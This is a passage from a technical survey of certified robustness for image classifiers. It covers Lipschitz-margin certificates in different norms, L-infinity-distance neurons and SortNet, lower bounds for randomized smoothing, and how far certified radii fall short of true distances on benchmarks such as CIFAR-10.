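| the prediction is constant in both balls | 0.0205 | 0.0103 |
| constants in both norms, with the same radii | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third row shows why the two-step argument needs Lipschitz constants and not just two certified balls. The second step starts at x + s, and a certificate for balls around x doesn't limit how fast the scores change there. A classifier could keep its prediction throughout both balls and switch immediately outside them. Croce and Hein prove that the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls has a radius of only √(r_∞² + (r₁ − r_∞)²/(d − 1)), which depends on d, while the radius from the convex hull does not.

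### Croce and Hein's version

The convex hull argument comes from Croce and Hein, who make different assumptions. They start with an affine classifier, whose scores are linear functions plus constants. For each rival class, the inputs where the predicted class scores higher form a half-space. A half-space that contains both balls also contains their convex hull, so the argument doesn't use Lipschitz constants.

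They also give the exact radius for every Lp norm between L1 and L-infinity:

r_p = r₁ / (r₁/r_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α is the fractional part of r₁/r_∞. The formula requires that neither ball contain the other, which means r_∞ < r₁ < d · r_∞. For L2 it equals √(r₁ · r_∞) when r₁/r_∞ is a whole number and is slightly larger otherwise.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is affine within each one, where every unit stays either on or off. Croce and Hein therefore compute r₁ and r_∞ as the distance from x to the border of its region or to the nearest plane where two classes tie, whichever is closer. This keeps the convex hull inside one region, but in an ordinary network the nearest border may be very close to x. Global Lipschitz constants don't need this restriction to one region, and local ones work if they hold throughout the hull. However, a Lipschitz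 bound has to allow for the steepest gradient anywhere in its domain, while Croce and Hein use the gradient at x.

To make the regions larger, Croce and Hein added a penalty to the training loss that pushes both kinds of obstacle away in L1 and L-infinity, with no L2 term. They tested the network on CIFAR-10 with radii of 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L-infinity. From the L1 and L-infinity radii, the formula gives an L2 radius of 0.125. The network classified 53.0% of the test images correctly. On the first 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy was 46.4% in L2 and 35.4% against all three balls together. No other training method they tried exceeded 2% on the combined test. These figures support the training method more than the hull certificate, because they came from separate verification software that checked each ball directly.

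In a second paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) examine whether the hull result is a useful rule of thumb for ordinary ReLU networks, without proving it. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks and trained it for three more epochs on a mixture of L1 and L-infinity attacks. With limits of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L-infinity, the hull formula gives an L2 radius of 0.61, while the union of the balls gives at most 0.22. The usual L2 test radius of 0.5 lies between the two. Accuracy under L2 attacks at that radius rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, although the extra training included no L2 attacks. Four methods that trained on L2 attacks reached 67.0% to 68.4%. This fits the conjecture that the hull result holds approximately for networks, though accuracy under attack can't prove it.

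An L1 constant can improve an L2 radius, but it doesn't remove the √d loss in converting from L2 to L-infinity. For the linear score with equal weights on all pixels, the L1 radius is √d times the L2 radius, the largest ratio any classifier can have, yet the L-infinity radius is still only the L2 radius divided by √d. Even the best possible L1 certificate therefore leaves the worst case unchanged. Certifying a larger L-infinity radius requires a bound on how the scores respond to L-infinity perturbations.

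## Certifying L-infinity perturbations directly

If a Lipschitz bound uses the L-infinity norm for inputs, the margin gives an L-infinity radius without the factor of √d lost in converting from an L2 radius. Finding a good bound is the hard part. Multiplying one norm per layer works much worse in L-infinity than in L2, and the Lipschitz networks with good L-infinity certificates use a different kind of neuron.

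### Why multiplying layer norms works poorly

A matrix stretches L-infinity distances by at most the largest L1 norm of any of its rows. For the earlier pair of 4 × 4 orthogonal layers, multiplying these norms gave a bound twice as large as converting from L2. The gap grows with width and depth. In an orthogonal 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose weights look like Gaussian noise, each row has an L1 norm of about 26. For three such layers in sequence, the product is about 17,000, while converting from L2 gives √1,024 = 32, because the conversion applies the factor of √d only once.

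Training can hold every row's L1 norm, and therefore the product, to at most 1, but this severely limits what the network can compute. In their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues study what they call standard Lipschitz networks, which combine such layers with activation functions that act on one number at a time and never move two numbers further apart, such as ReLU or the absolute value.

The test cases are symmetric Boolean functions, such as AND, OR and majority, which take d bits and return a zero or a one that depends only on how many of the bits are one. Theorem 3.5 states that for every such function that isn't constant, there is a set of inputs, labelled by the function, on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) for every input. Other 1-Lipschitz functions certify a radius of 1/2 on the same set.

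The bound for OR has a short proof. The dataset consists of the all-zeros input, labelled 0, and the d inputs with exactly one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, labelled 1.

- Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron by at most |w_i|, so its changes over all d switches add up to at most 1.
- A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these neurons, with a total absolute weight of at most 1. Its changes therefore also add up to at most 1, and the same holds in every later layer, up to the logits.
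- For the difference between the two logits, the changes add up to at most 2, so at least one switch changes it by no more than 2/d.
- That switch changes the correct label, so the margins before and after it add up to at most 2/d. The smaller one is at most 1/d, and half of that is 1/(2d).

With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the limit is 0.16/255, while the ideal radius is 127.5/255.

The theorem limits the certificate, not the classifier. For two inputs, the score max(x_1, x_2) − 1/2 computes OR with a true radius of 1/2 at all three points, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly:

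max(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(−x_2).

The first layer has norm 2 and the last has norm 3, so the product of the layer norms is 6 and the certified radius is 0.5/6 = 0.083. Dividing each layer's weights by its norm, and adjusting the biases to match, gives a standard Lipschitz network with the same predictions and the same certificate. The limit of 1/(2d) therefore applies to any plain ReLU network certified by multiplying layer norms. Pairwise constants for the last layer don't help, because the argument for OR then gives the same bound. A method that analyses several layers together could find the true constant of 1, and Zhang and colleagues expect such methods to avoid the limit but certify more slowly.

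The theorem also applies only to particular datasets. If every input in one class is all zeros and every input in the other is all ones, the average of an input's coordinates separates the classes with a radius of 1/2, and a standard Lipschitz network can compute that average. Real classes usually differ in many pixels at once, so the theorem doesn't determine how well these networks do on photographs.

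Theorem 3.6, a companion result, shows that for any k, a standard Lipschitz network approximating the k-th largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input. Always answering 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large d the network hardly improves on a constant. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the weighted sums. Anil and colleagues had earlier attributed it to activations such as ReLU, whose slope is below 1 in places, but the theorem also covers the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. These results don't carry over to L2, where experiments suggest that Lipschitz networks are expressive enough, although nobody had proved it.

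Networks that compare values with one another can avoid the limit. Anil and colleagues' GroupSort architecture replaces the activation function with a step that sorts the neurons' outputs within small groups, in practice pairs. Finding the largest of d numbers by comparing pairs takes many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network needs more than log₂(d) layers to approximate the maximum, or at least 11 for MNIST. They also prove that some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d. Earlier work had used at most four layers. On MNIST, a GroupSort network with 97.0% clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of 79.0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 and only 2.0% at 0.3.

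### The L-infinity-distance neuron

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, drop the weighted sum altogether. Their neuron stores a vector w and a bias b, and outputs its L-infinity distance from the input plus the bias:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖_∞ + b.

For x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and b = −0.1, the absolute differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The largest is 0.6, and adding b gives an output of 0.5. The neuron needs no activation function, because the distance is already nonlinear.

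If every input moves by at most 0.05, the neuron's output moves by at most 0.05, by the triangle inequality. In an ordinary neuron the effects of the input changes can add up, but this neuron's output depends only on the largest difference. The same bound holds for every neuron in the layer, and the L-infinity norm of the layer's output change is the largest of the individual changes, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz however many neurons it has. Any stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

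This works only in L-infinity. A neuron that measured L2 distance would also be 1-Lipschitz, but if n such neurons each changed by 0.05, the layer's output would move by 0.05 × √n in L2 distance.

The last layer has one neuron per class. A small distance means a good match, so the network uses the negated outputs as logits. Each logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so bounding the logits separately gives a certified radius of margin/2, with no factor that depends on d. If the two largest logits are −0.30 and −0.42, the margin is 0.12 and the radius is 0.06, or about 15/255.

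These networks can represent the functions that standard Lipschitz networks fail on. If every entry of w is −c and the bias is also −c, with c large enough, the neuron outputs the largest input, so a single neuron can compute OR with the ideal radius of 1/2. Two layers can represent every Boolean function, and deeper networks of width d + 2 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set of inputs.

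*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* includes a more concrete construction. Suppose any two images with different labels in a dataset are more than 2r apart in L-infinity distance. Each neuron in the first layer stores one image and outputs its distance from the input. The second layer gives each class a logit equal to minus the distance to the nearest stored image of that class. At a stored image, the correct logit is 0 and every other logit is below −2r, so the certified radius exceeds r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual test radius of 8/255. Like the nearest-point classifier of Leino and colleagues, this network only memorises its data, and the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

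### Training the distance network

Gradient descent makes little progress on this network because each distance depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained it directly, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch. They therefore started with L_p distances at p = 8, which depend on all the coordinates, raised p gradually to 1,000 and finished with the true L-infinity distance. Ordinary batch normalization rescales each neuron's output, which changes the Lipschitz constant, so they kept only its shift.

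This network of distance layers had a certified accuracy of 33.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Replacing the last layer with a small ordinary network raised it to 35.4%. Because the distance layers are 1-Lipschitz, changing each pixel by at most ε changes each feature by at most ε. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, then certifies the small network on those features.

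*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* traces a flaw in the 2021 training method to the L_p distances. A layer of L_p neurons with d inputs can have an L-infinity Lipschitz constant as large as d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the layer bounds multiply to 568, so a large margin early in training did not imply a large certified radius. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches a threshold. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, but the 2021 threshold was 80/255, and lower thresholds gave worse results even on the training images. Only 1.62% of those images ended up with margins above 80/255. For nearly all the others, minimizing the loss meant increasing the average margin, regardless of the radius to be certified.

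The remedy was to start mainly with cross-entropy, which has no threshold, and shift to a hinge loss as p grew and the constant approached 1. The hinge loss gives no gradient on misclassified images, so late training concentrates on images it might still certify. With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.1% at 8/255 and from 19.3% to 29.0% at 16/255.

### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest difference, so Zhang and colleagues designed SortNet to use them all. Each SortNet neuron adds a bias to each input, applies an activation function, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Sorting preserves the L-infinity bound, because if no number moves by more than t, the k-th largest can't move by more than t either. SortNet is therefore also 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate is again margin/2.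 With the absolute value as activation and all the weight on the largest value, the neuron becomes a distance neuron.

Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron is slow, so the practical version uses the fixed weights (1−ρ), (1−ρ)ρ, (1−ρ)ρ² and so on, which allow a random calculation to replace the sorting in training. With ρ = 0.3 and the differences from the earlier example, the sorted values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.483. The random calculation keeps each value with probability 0.7, sets it to zero otherwise, and takes the maximum. The result is 0.6 with probability 0.7, 0.3 with probability 0.21, and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 0.483.

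A SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a small gain over the improved distance network. The gain was larger at 2/255, from 54.1% to 56.7%. PGD attacks at 8/255 reduced the SortNet's accuracy to 41.5%, so a tighter certificate could add at most 1.1 points. Most of the shortfall comes from the classifier itself, whose clean accuracy is 54.8%.

SortNet still serves as a benchmark. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use it to test a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. If a perturbation of size at most ε has changed the prediction, the perturbed image can't have a certified radius above ε, because the original image is within ε of it and is classified differently. The detector can therefore catch all such attacks by rejecting every input whose margin is too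 small to certify ε, though it also rejects some harmless inputs. They apply this method in L2, where SortNet's Lipschitz constant for each logit is also at most 1.

### Direct certificates against converted ones

Conversion from L2 was competitive at small radii. Salman and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 in L-infinity by using randomized smoothing to certify an L2 radius of 0.435 and dividing by √d. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reported that this method had a certified accuracy of 60.8%, which they raised to 62.6% by changing the training loss to TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The next best method in their comparison reached 54.0%.

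The table compares CIFAR-10 results from 2019 to 2022. COLT, a method by Balunovic and Vechev, trains an ordinary network and verifies it with a mixed-integer solver. Verifying the test set takes days with COLT and eight seconds with SortNet.

| Method | Clean, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, 2021 training | 60.3% | 50.9% | 56.8% | 33.3% |
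| Distance network, later training | 60.6% | 54.1% | 54.3% | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 66.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| SortNet with a small ordinary network on top | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| Smoothing, converted (Salman and colleagues) | 82.1% | 60.8% | 53.0% | 24.0% |
| Smoothing with TRADES, converted (Blum and colleagues) | 78.8% | 62.6% | not given | not given |

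Smoothing leads at 2/255 in both clean and certified accuracy, though its guarantee holds only with high probability. At 8/255 the direct certificates lead by 16 points. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image and an error rate of 0.1%, smoothing can certify an L2 radius of at most 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation, even if every copy gets the same label. The TRADES network used a standard deviation of 0.12, so smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.46, just above the 0.435 needed for 2/255. Certifying 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and therefore a standard deviation of at least 0.46, nearly four times what the network used.

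Deterministic L2 networks have since also become competitive at 2/255. Converting L2 certificates to L-infinity gives Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at 1.95/255. SortNet's best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 56.9%, but it classifies only 67.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.7% for LipNeXt.

Conversion also did better on ImageNet, even though √d is 388 for full-size images. The larger SortNet model certified 9.5% at 1/255 on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At full size, certifying 1/255 by conversion requires an L2 radius of 388/255, or 1.52. The best smoothed classifiers of Salman and colleagues certified 38% of images at an L2 radius of 1.5 and 28% at 2, so conversion gives at least 28% at 1/255. The comparison is rough because the image sizes differ, the smoothing results come from only 500 test images, and Salman and colleagues picked the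 best classifier for each radius.

### Lower bounds for randomized smoothing

Two papers from 2020 show that using a different kind of noise can't avoid the loss of √d in certifying L-infinity perturbations if the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier.

Blum and colleagues consider any noise distribution with the following property: whatever the base classifier, if the winning class leads the vote by more than δ, no L-infinity perturbation of size up to ε changes the prediction. Their Theorem 1.2 implies that the mean square of the noise, averaged over the pixels, must be at least

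(ε² · d / 800) · (1 − δ) / δ².

The typical noise per pixel must therefore grow in proportion to ε · √d. They also prove that at least 99% of the pixels need noise that grows at this rate, so a distribution can't concentrate the noise in a few pixels. For L2 perturbations, constant noise per pixel is enough.

The proof starts from the fact that if the guarantee covers a perturbation v, adding v to the noise can hardly change the noise's distribution. Otherwise some base classifier could distinguish the shifted noise from the original, and its smoothed prediction would flip. The noise must therefore be widely spread along v relative to v's L2 length. A perturbation that changes every pixel by ε or −ε has an L-infinity norm of only ε but an L2 length of ε · √d. At least d/2 perturbations of about this length are perpendicular to one another, and the noise must be that widely spread along each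 of them.

Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do. Their theorem supports this for how the required noise grows with d, but its constant is loose. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, the theorem gives a minimum noise level of 0.087, while Gaussian smoothing needs a standard deviation of 2.6. Another distribution might therefore need much less noise than the Gaussian here without contradicting the theorem.

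Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, leave less room, but only for noise drawn independently for each pixel from one symmetric, continuous distribution. Let σ be its standard deviation, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the top two classes, with p_A at least one half. The largest L-infinity radius that holds for every classifier with these probabilities is at most

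σ / (2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, this upper bound is 0.95/√d. The Gaussian certificate gives 0.53/√d, so no other noise of this kind could double the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound is 4.4/255 and the Gaussian radius is 2.4/255.

The hard case is a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixels. Raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by d · ε, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ · √d, so the prediction can flip once ε is around σ/√d. Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse, even though the L-infinity ball is also a cube. Its largest certified radius is below 2√3 · σ/d, or 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. When d is large, shifting a cube slightly along every axis leaves little overlap with the original, so a base classifier could separate the two.

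More noise doesn't always destroy the information in an image. Blum and colleagues warn that the required noise will eventually dominate the image as d grows. But when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels and doubled the noise from 0.12 to 0.24, in proportion to √d, certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius stayed about the same. Enlarging an image repeats information across neighbouring pixels, so a network can average out the extra noise. This may also be why conversion remained useful on full-size ImageNet images.

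Both lower bounds require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, so they don't apply to a network with a known L-infinity Lipschitz constant. If every logit of the base network has a constant of 1, its average over noisy copies of the input does too, whatever the noise, because averaging can't make a function steeper. The certified radius is then half the margin between the averaged logits, in any number of dimensions. Without noise, this is the certificate of the distance network and SortNet. Its size depends on the margins that training achieves, which the lower bounds don't limit.

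## How far the certified radius falls short of the true distance

The certified radius is the largest that can be proved from the margin and the Lipschitz constant alone. An actual network's decision boundary can be much further from the input than this, because the network is usually less steep than the worst function that fits those two numbers.

### No larger radius from the same information

If we know only the logits at x and a joint L2 Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is margin/(√2 · L). Zhang and colleagues derive this radius from how far the logits must move before the prediction can change. To reach the nearest tie between the predicted class y and a rival j, F_y falls and F_j rises by half the margin each. This moves the logit vector by margin/√2, which requires an input change of at least margin/(√2 · L).

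They add, in Remark B.2, that every step of this argument can hold with equality. A linear function is enough to show it. Take a unit vector u and let

F(x + δ) = F(x) + L · (u · δ) · (e_j − e_y) / √2,

where e_i again has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This function has the given logits at x and a joint constant of exactly L. A move of margin/(√2 · L) along u makes y and j tie when j is the runner-up, and any further move changes the prediction. Nothing we know rules this function out, so no valid proof can certify more.

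In the cat example, the joint constant of 10 gave a radius of 0.106. The linear function with that constant lowers "cat" from 4.1 to 3.35 and raises "dog" from 2.6 to 3.35 over exactly that distance.

The formula with pairwise constants can't be improved either. If F_y stays fixed and each rival j rises at the rate L_yj along u, every margin shrinks as fast as its constant allows. The difference between two rivals j and k changes at the rate |L_yj − L_yk|, which is at most the exact constant for that pair, by the triangle inequality.

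Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network. Pairwise constants raised the radius in the cat example from 0.106 to 0.4, and constants that hold only near the input can raise it further.

### Three sources of the gap

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the distance between the certificate and the boundary into three steps:

margin/L ≤ margin/L_global ≤ margin/L_local ≤ distance to the nearest adversarial example.

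Here L is the proven bound, L_global is the exact Lipschitz constant, and L_local is the exact constant near the input. The first step leaves a gap because the product of layer bounds is a loose bound on L_global, and the second because the network may be steeper elsewhere than near this input.

The last step can also underestimate the distance to the boundary, because the margin may not shrink at the maximum local rate the whole way there. Suppose a score with a single input equals 1 at x, falls at a rate of 1 to the right and rises at a rate of 4 to the left. The boundary is at a distance of 1, but the certified radius is only 0.25, because the local constant depends on rises as well as falls and is therefore 4.

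Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the size of each step for a small convolutional network on MNIST. They compared ordinary training with their own method, Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), which requires the margin to exceed a multiple of the Lipschitz bound.

| Training | Proven bound ÷ global constant | Global ÷ local constant | Adversarial distance ÷ local radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
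| LMT | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three ratios multiply to 82. This is consistent with the medians, since the median certified radius is 0.012 and the median adversarial perturbation has a size of 0.97. Nearly all of the gap comes from the proven bound. For the LMT network, the median ratio between the adversarial distance and the certified radius is only 1.72. Its median certified radius is 1.02, slightly larger than the median adversarial perturbation for the ordinary network.

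These ratios are estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues approximated the global and local constants with the largest gradients they could find, which may be smaller than the true maxima. For the adversarial distance, they used the attack from *DeepFool* (2015), which repeatedly replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation, until the prediction changes. The perturbation it finds does change the prediction but may not be the shortest one that does.

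If the global constant is underestimated, the first ratio is too large, and the layer product is loose by less than a factor of 39.9. The second and third ratios could be off in either direction. Both estimated constants cancel in the product of all three ratios, leaving only the adversarial distance uncertain. DeepFool can only overestimate that distance, so the true overall gap is at most this product.

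An adversarially trained network, which learns from attacked images, had a third ratio above 2.4. Even with an exact local Lipschitz constant for every image, its certified radii would therefore have been much smaller than the perturbations DeepFool found.

Leino and colleagues measured the first two steps on larger networks. They started from 100 random pairs of test images and used gradient ascent on both images in each pair to maximise the change in a margin divided by the distance between the images. The largest value they found is a lower bound on the global constant. For local constants, they kept both points within the test radius of one test image and averaged the results over 100 images.

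| Data and training | Proven global bound | Steepest found anywhere | Average steepest found near an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training again leaves the proven bound very loose. With GloRo, the bound is at most 1.2 times the true global constant on MNIST, 1.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 times on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues note that the search gets harder as the number of pixels grows, so it may account for some of the apparent looseness on the larger images. When training on those datasets, they also ran fewer steps of the power method, which estimates the layer norms. More steps might have tightened the bounds.

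The step from global to local constants is larger here than in the earlier experiment, between 2.4 and 7.4 for the GloRo networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues' search may have missed steep regions far from the data, which would make the global constant look closer to the local one. Differences in the networks and in how each paper defined "near" could also explain the larger step.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

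The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy also measures the gap, since the first is an upper bound and the second a lower bound on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust. For GloRo in 2021, the difference was 10.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 and 19.1 points on MNIST at a radius of 1.58.

The measured constants explain part of the CIFAR-10 difference. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the proven bound with the steepest slope they found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The exact global constant could certify at most 64% for this network, and possibly less, because a steeper slope may exist. A tighter global bound could therefore close at most about six of the 10.8 points. The other five come from the difference between global and local steepness, from margins that shrink more slowly than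 the local maximum slope, and from images on which PGD missed an adversarial example.

Leino and colleagues also collected results from other methods of the time, all for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Cayley and BCOP build networks from orthogonal layers, BCP uses local Lipschitz bounds, and KW bounds the network's outputs with linear programming.

| Method | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Difference |
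|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 69.2% | 58.4% | 10.8 |
| Cayley | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 |
| BCOP | 64.4% | 58.7% | 5.7 |
| BCP | 60.8% | 51.3% | 9.5 |
| LMT | 58.3% | 38.1% | 20.2 |
| KW | 56.2% | 50.9% | 5.3 |

Most of these numbers come from the original papers, which used different architectures and data processing, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the table shows that a small difference does not mean a network is robust. KW has the smallest difference, but its network is the easiest to fool. GloRo's certificates miss twice as many robust images as KW's but still cover more images overall.

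For recent networks, clean accuracy gives a cruder upper bound on robust accuracy, because a misclassified image can't count as correct and robust. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), classifies 87.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when its training includes generated images, and Hu and colleagues list its certified accuracy at 36/255 as 78.3%. So at most 8.9% of the test images are robust at this radius but not certified. For GloRo, the gap was 18.6 points with clean accuracy as the upper bound, and more than 8.9 points even with PGD. For the best LipNeXt network of 2026, clean accuracy limits the gap to 11.0 points.

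This method provides little information at larger radii. At 108/255, LipNeXt's clean and certified accuracy are 37 points apart, but most of the images in that gap could have real adversarial examples within that radius. We would need a strong attack to determine how much of the gap is due to the certificate being loose.

The difference can be very small: for SortNet in L-infinity at 8/255, it was only 1.1 points.

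### The objection to Lipschitz bounds

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the usual Lipschitz certificates could not become much stronger. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST and added a penalty on the product of the two layer norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii, but a stronger one reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the radii. The same happened on the training images, so the penalised networks were underfitting, and adding layers helped little.

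Their explanation starts from the absolute value, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network computes it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has an L-infinity norm of 1. The second layer adds its two inputs and has a norm of 2. The product of the norms is 2, so the certified radius is half of what it should be.

Any ReLU network that computes |x| has L-infinity layer norms that multiply to at least 2, whatever its weights. Huster and colleagues define the intrinsic variability of a function's slope as the total amount the slope changes along a line, plus its absolute value at each end. They prove that a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so its intrinsic variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and k must be at least 2.

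The shortfall grows with the number of corners in the function. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n corners has an intrinsic variability of 2n + 2, so k must be at least n + 1. With nine corners, the layer product certifies at most a tenth of the true distance from a peak to the nearest zero, even though the zigzag's Lipschitz constant is still 1. A sine wave has infinitely many bends, so no finite k is enough to approximate it everywhere.

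Huster and colleagues' proof of the limit covers only L-infinity. They say that the limit extends to L2 because a matrix's spectral norm is at most its L-infinity norm, but this isn't true of every matrix. For example, a column of two ones has an L-infinity norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2.

Despite its title, the paper criticizes the layer-by-layer calculation of the Lipschitz constant. It also tests a method that bounds two layers together by considering every combination of active and inactive ReLU units. This method gives the correct constant of 1 for |x| and certified more robustness on MNIST. Its bound is still loose for some functions because it includes combinations that no input can produce.

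Another remedy is to change the activation. MinMax, the pairwise version of GroupSort, can compute |x| with a tight Lipschitz bound. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Each layer has an L2 norm of 1, so the product is also 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant of |x|.

Leino and colleagues used MinMax for their main results and compared it with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 51.0% with the better of two ReLU networks to 58.4% with MinMax. Accuracy under PGD rose by about as much, from 61.3% to 69.2%, so MinMax produced a more robust classifier with certificates about as tight as before. This fits Huster and colleagues' diagnosis that bounded ReLU networks lack the flexibility to fit the data.

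### Why a global constant can be enough

Hein and Andriushchenko's objection that global constants are too coarse applies even when the constant is exact. But the constant depends on how steep the scores are, and different score functions can give the same predictions. Suppose a score function of one input x equals 1 up to x = 0.45, falls linearly to −1 at x = 0.55, and stays there. Its global constant is 20, which certifies a radius of 1/20 = 0.05 at x = 0. A local constant certifies 0.45, since the score is flat up to there. The score 0.5 − x has the same sign at every input, so it gives the same predictions, but its global constant is 1, which certifies 0.5 at x = 0, the full distance to the boundary.

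Theorem 3 of Leino and colleagues, an existence result based on the nearest-point classifier, generalizes this idea. It shows that if local constants certify a radius of ε at every point of a finite set, a global constant can do the same. The proof for two classes goes as follows.

- Two points of the set with different labels are more than 2ε apart, because their certified balls can't overlap.
- Give every input the label of the nearest point in the set. Any input on the resulting boundary is equally far from two points with different labels, so it is more than ε from both of them. All other points of the set are at least as far away.
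- Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary divided by ε, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other.
- For two inputs on the same side, the distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between the inputs. For two inputs on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the length of the line. Either way, g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε.
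- Dividing |g(x)| by 1/ε gives the distance from x to the boundary, which is more than ε at every point of the set.

Huster and colleagues had already proved a similar result in 2018. If points with different labels are more than c apart, their construction centers a cone on each point. The score is 1 or −1 at the point, depending on its label, and reaches zero at a distance of c/2. The resulting function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and certifies a radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in L2, so this construction could certify a radius of 2.29 for them, about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255.

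Neither result shows that training can find such a function or that it would be accurate on new images, and Huster and colleagues expect theirs to generalise poorly. A network that represents such a function could also have a layer product far above its true Lipschitz constant, which was the original objection, and Leino and colleagues accept that Theorem 3 doesn't answer it. Their measured bounds answer it better, since they show that training can make the layer product fairly tight on real data.

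### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

The score 0.5 − x in the example is a signed distance, meaning that its absolute value is the distance to the boundary and its sign gives the class. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) defines this function for any two-class classifier whose classes are suitably closed sets. Replacing a classifier's score with its signed distance F leaves every prediction the same, except possibly on the boundary. F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius is |F(x)|, which equals the true distance.

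This gives a stronger version of Theorem 3 for two classes. If local constants certify some inputs of a network, the signed distance to that same network's boundary certifies a radius at least as large at each of them. This holds even for infinitely many inputs and does not require switching to a nearest-point classifier. The predictions are those of the original network, so generalisation is no longer a problem. The score is still difficult to compute, because it requires finding the distance to the boundary, which the certificate was meant to avoid.

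The same argument shows that a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't in itself reduce accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* applies the construction to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate for the data. The signed distance to that classifier's decision boundary has the same error rate. The certified radii may still be tiny if the classes lie close together.

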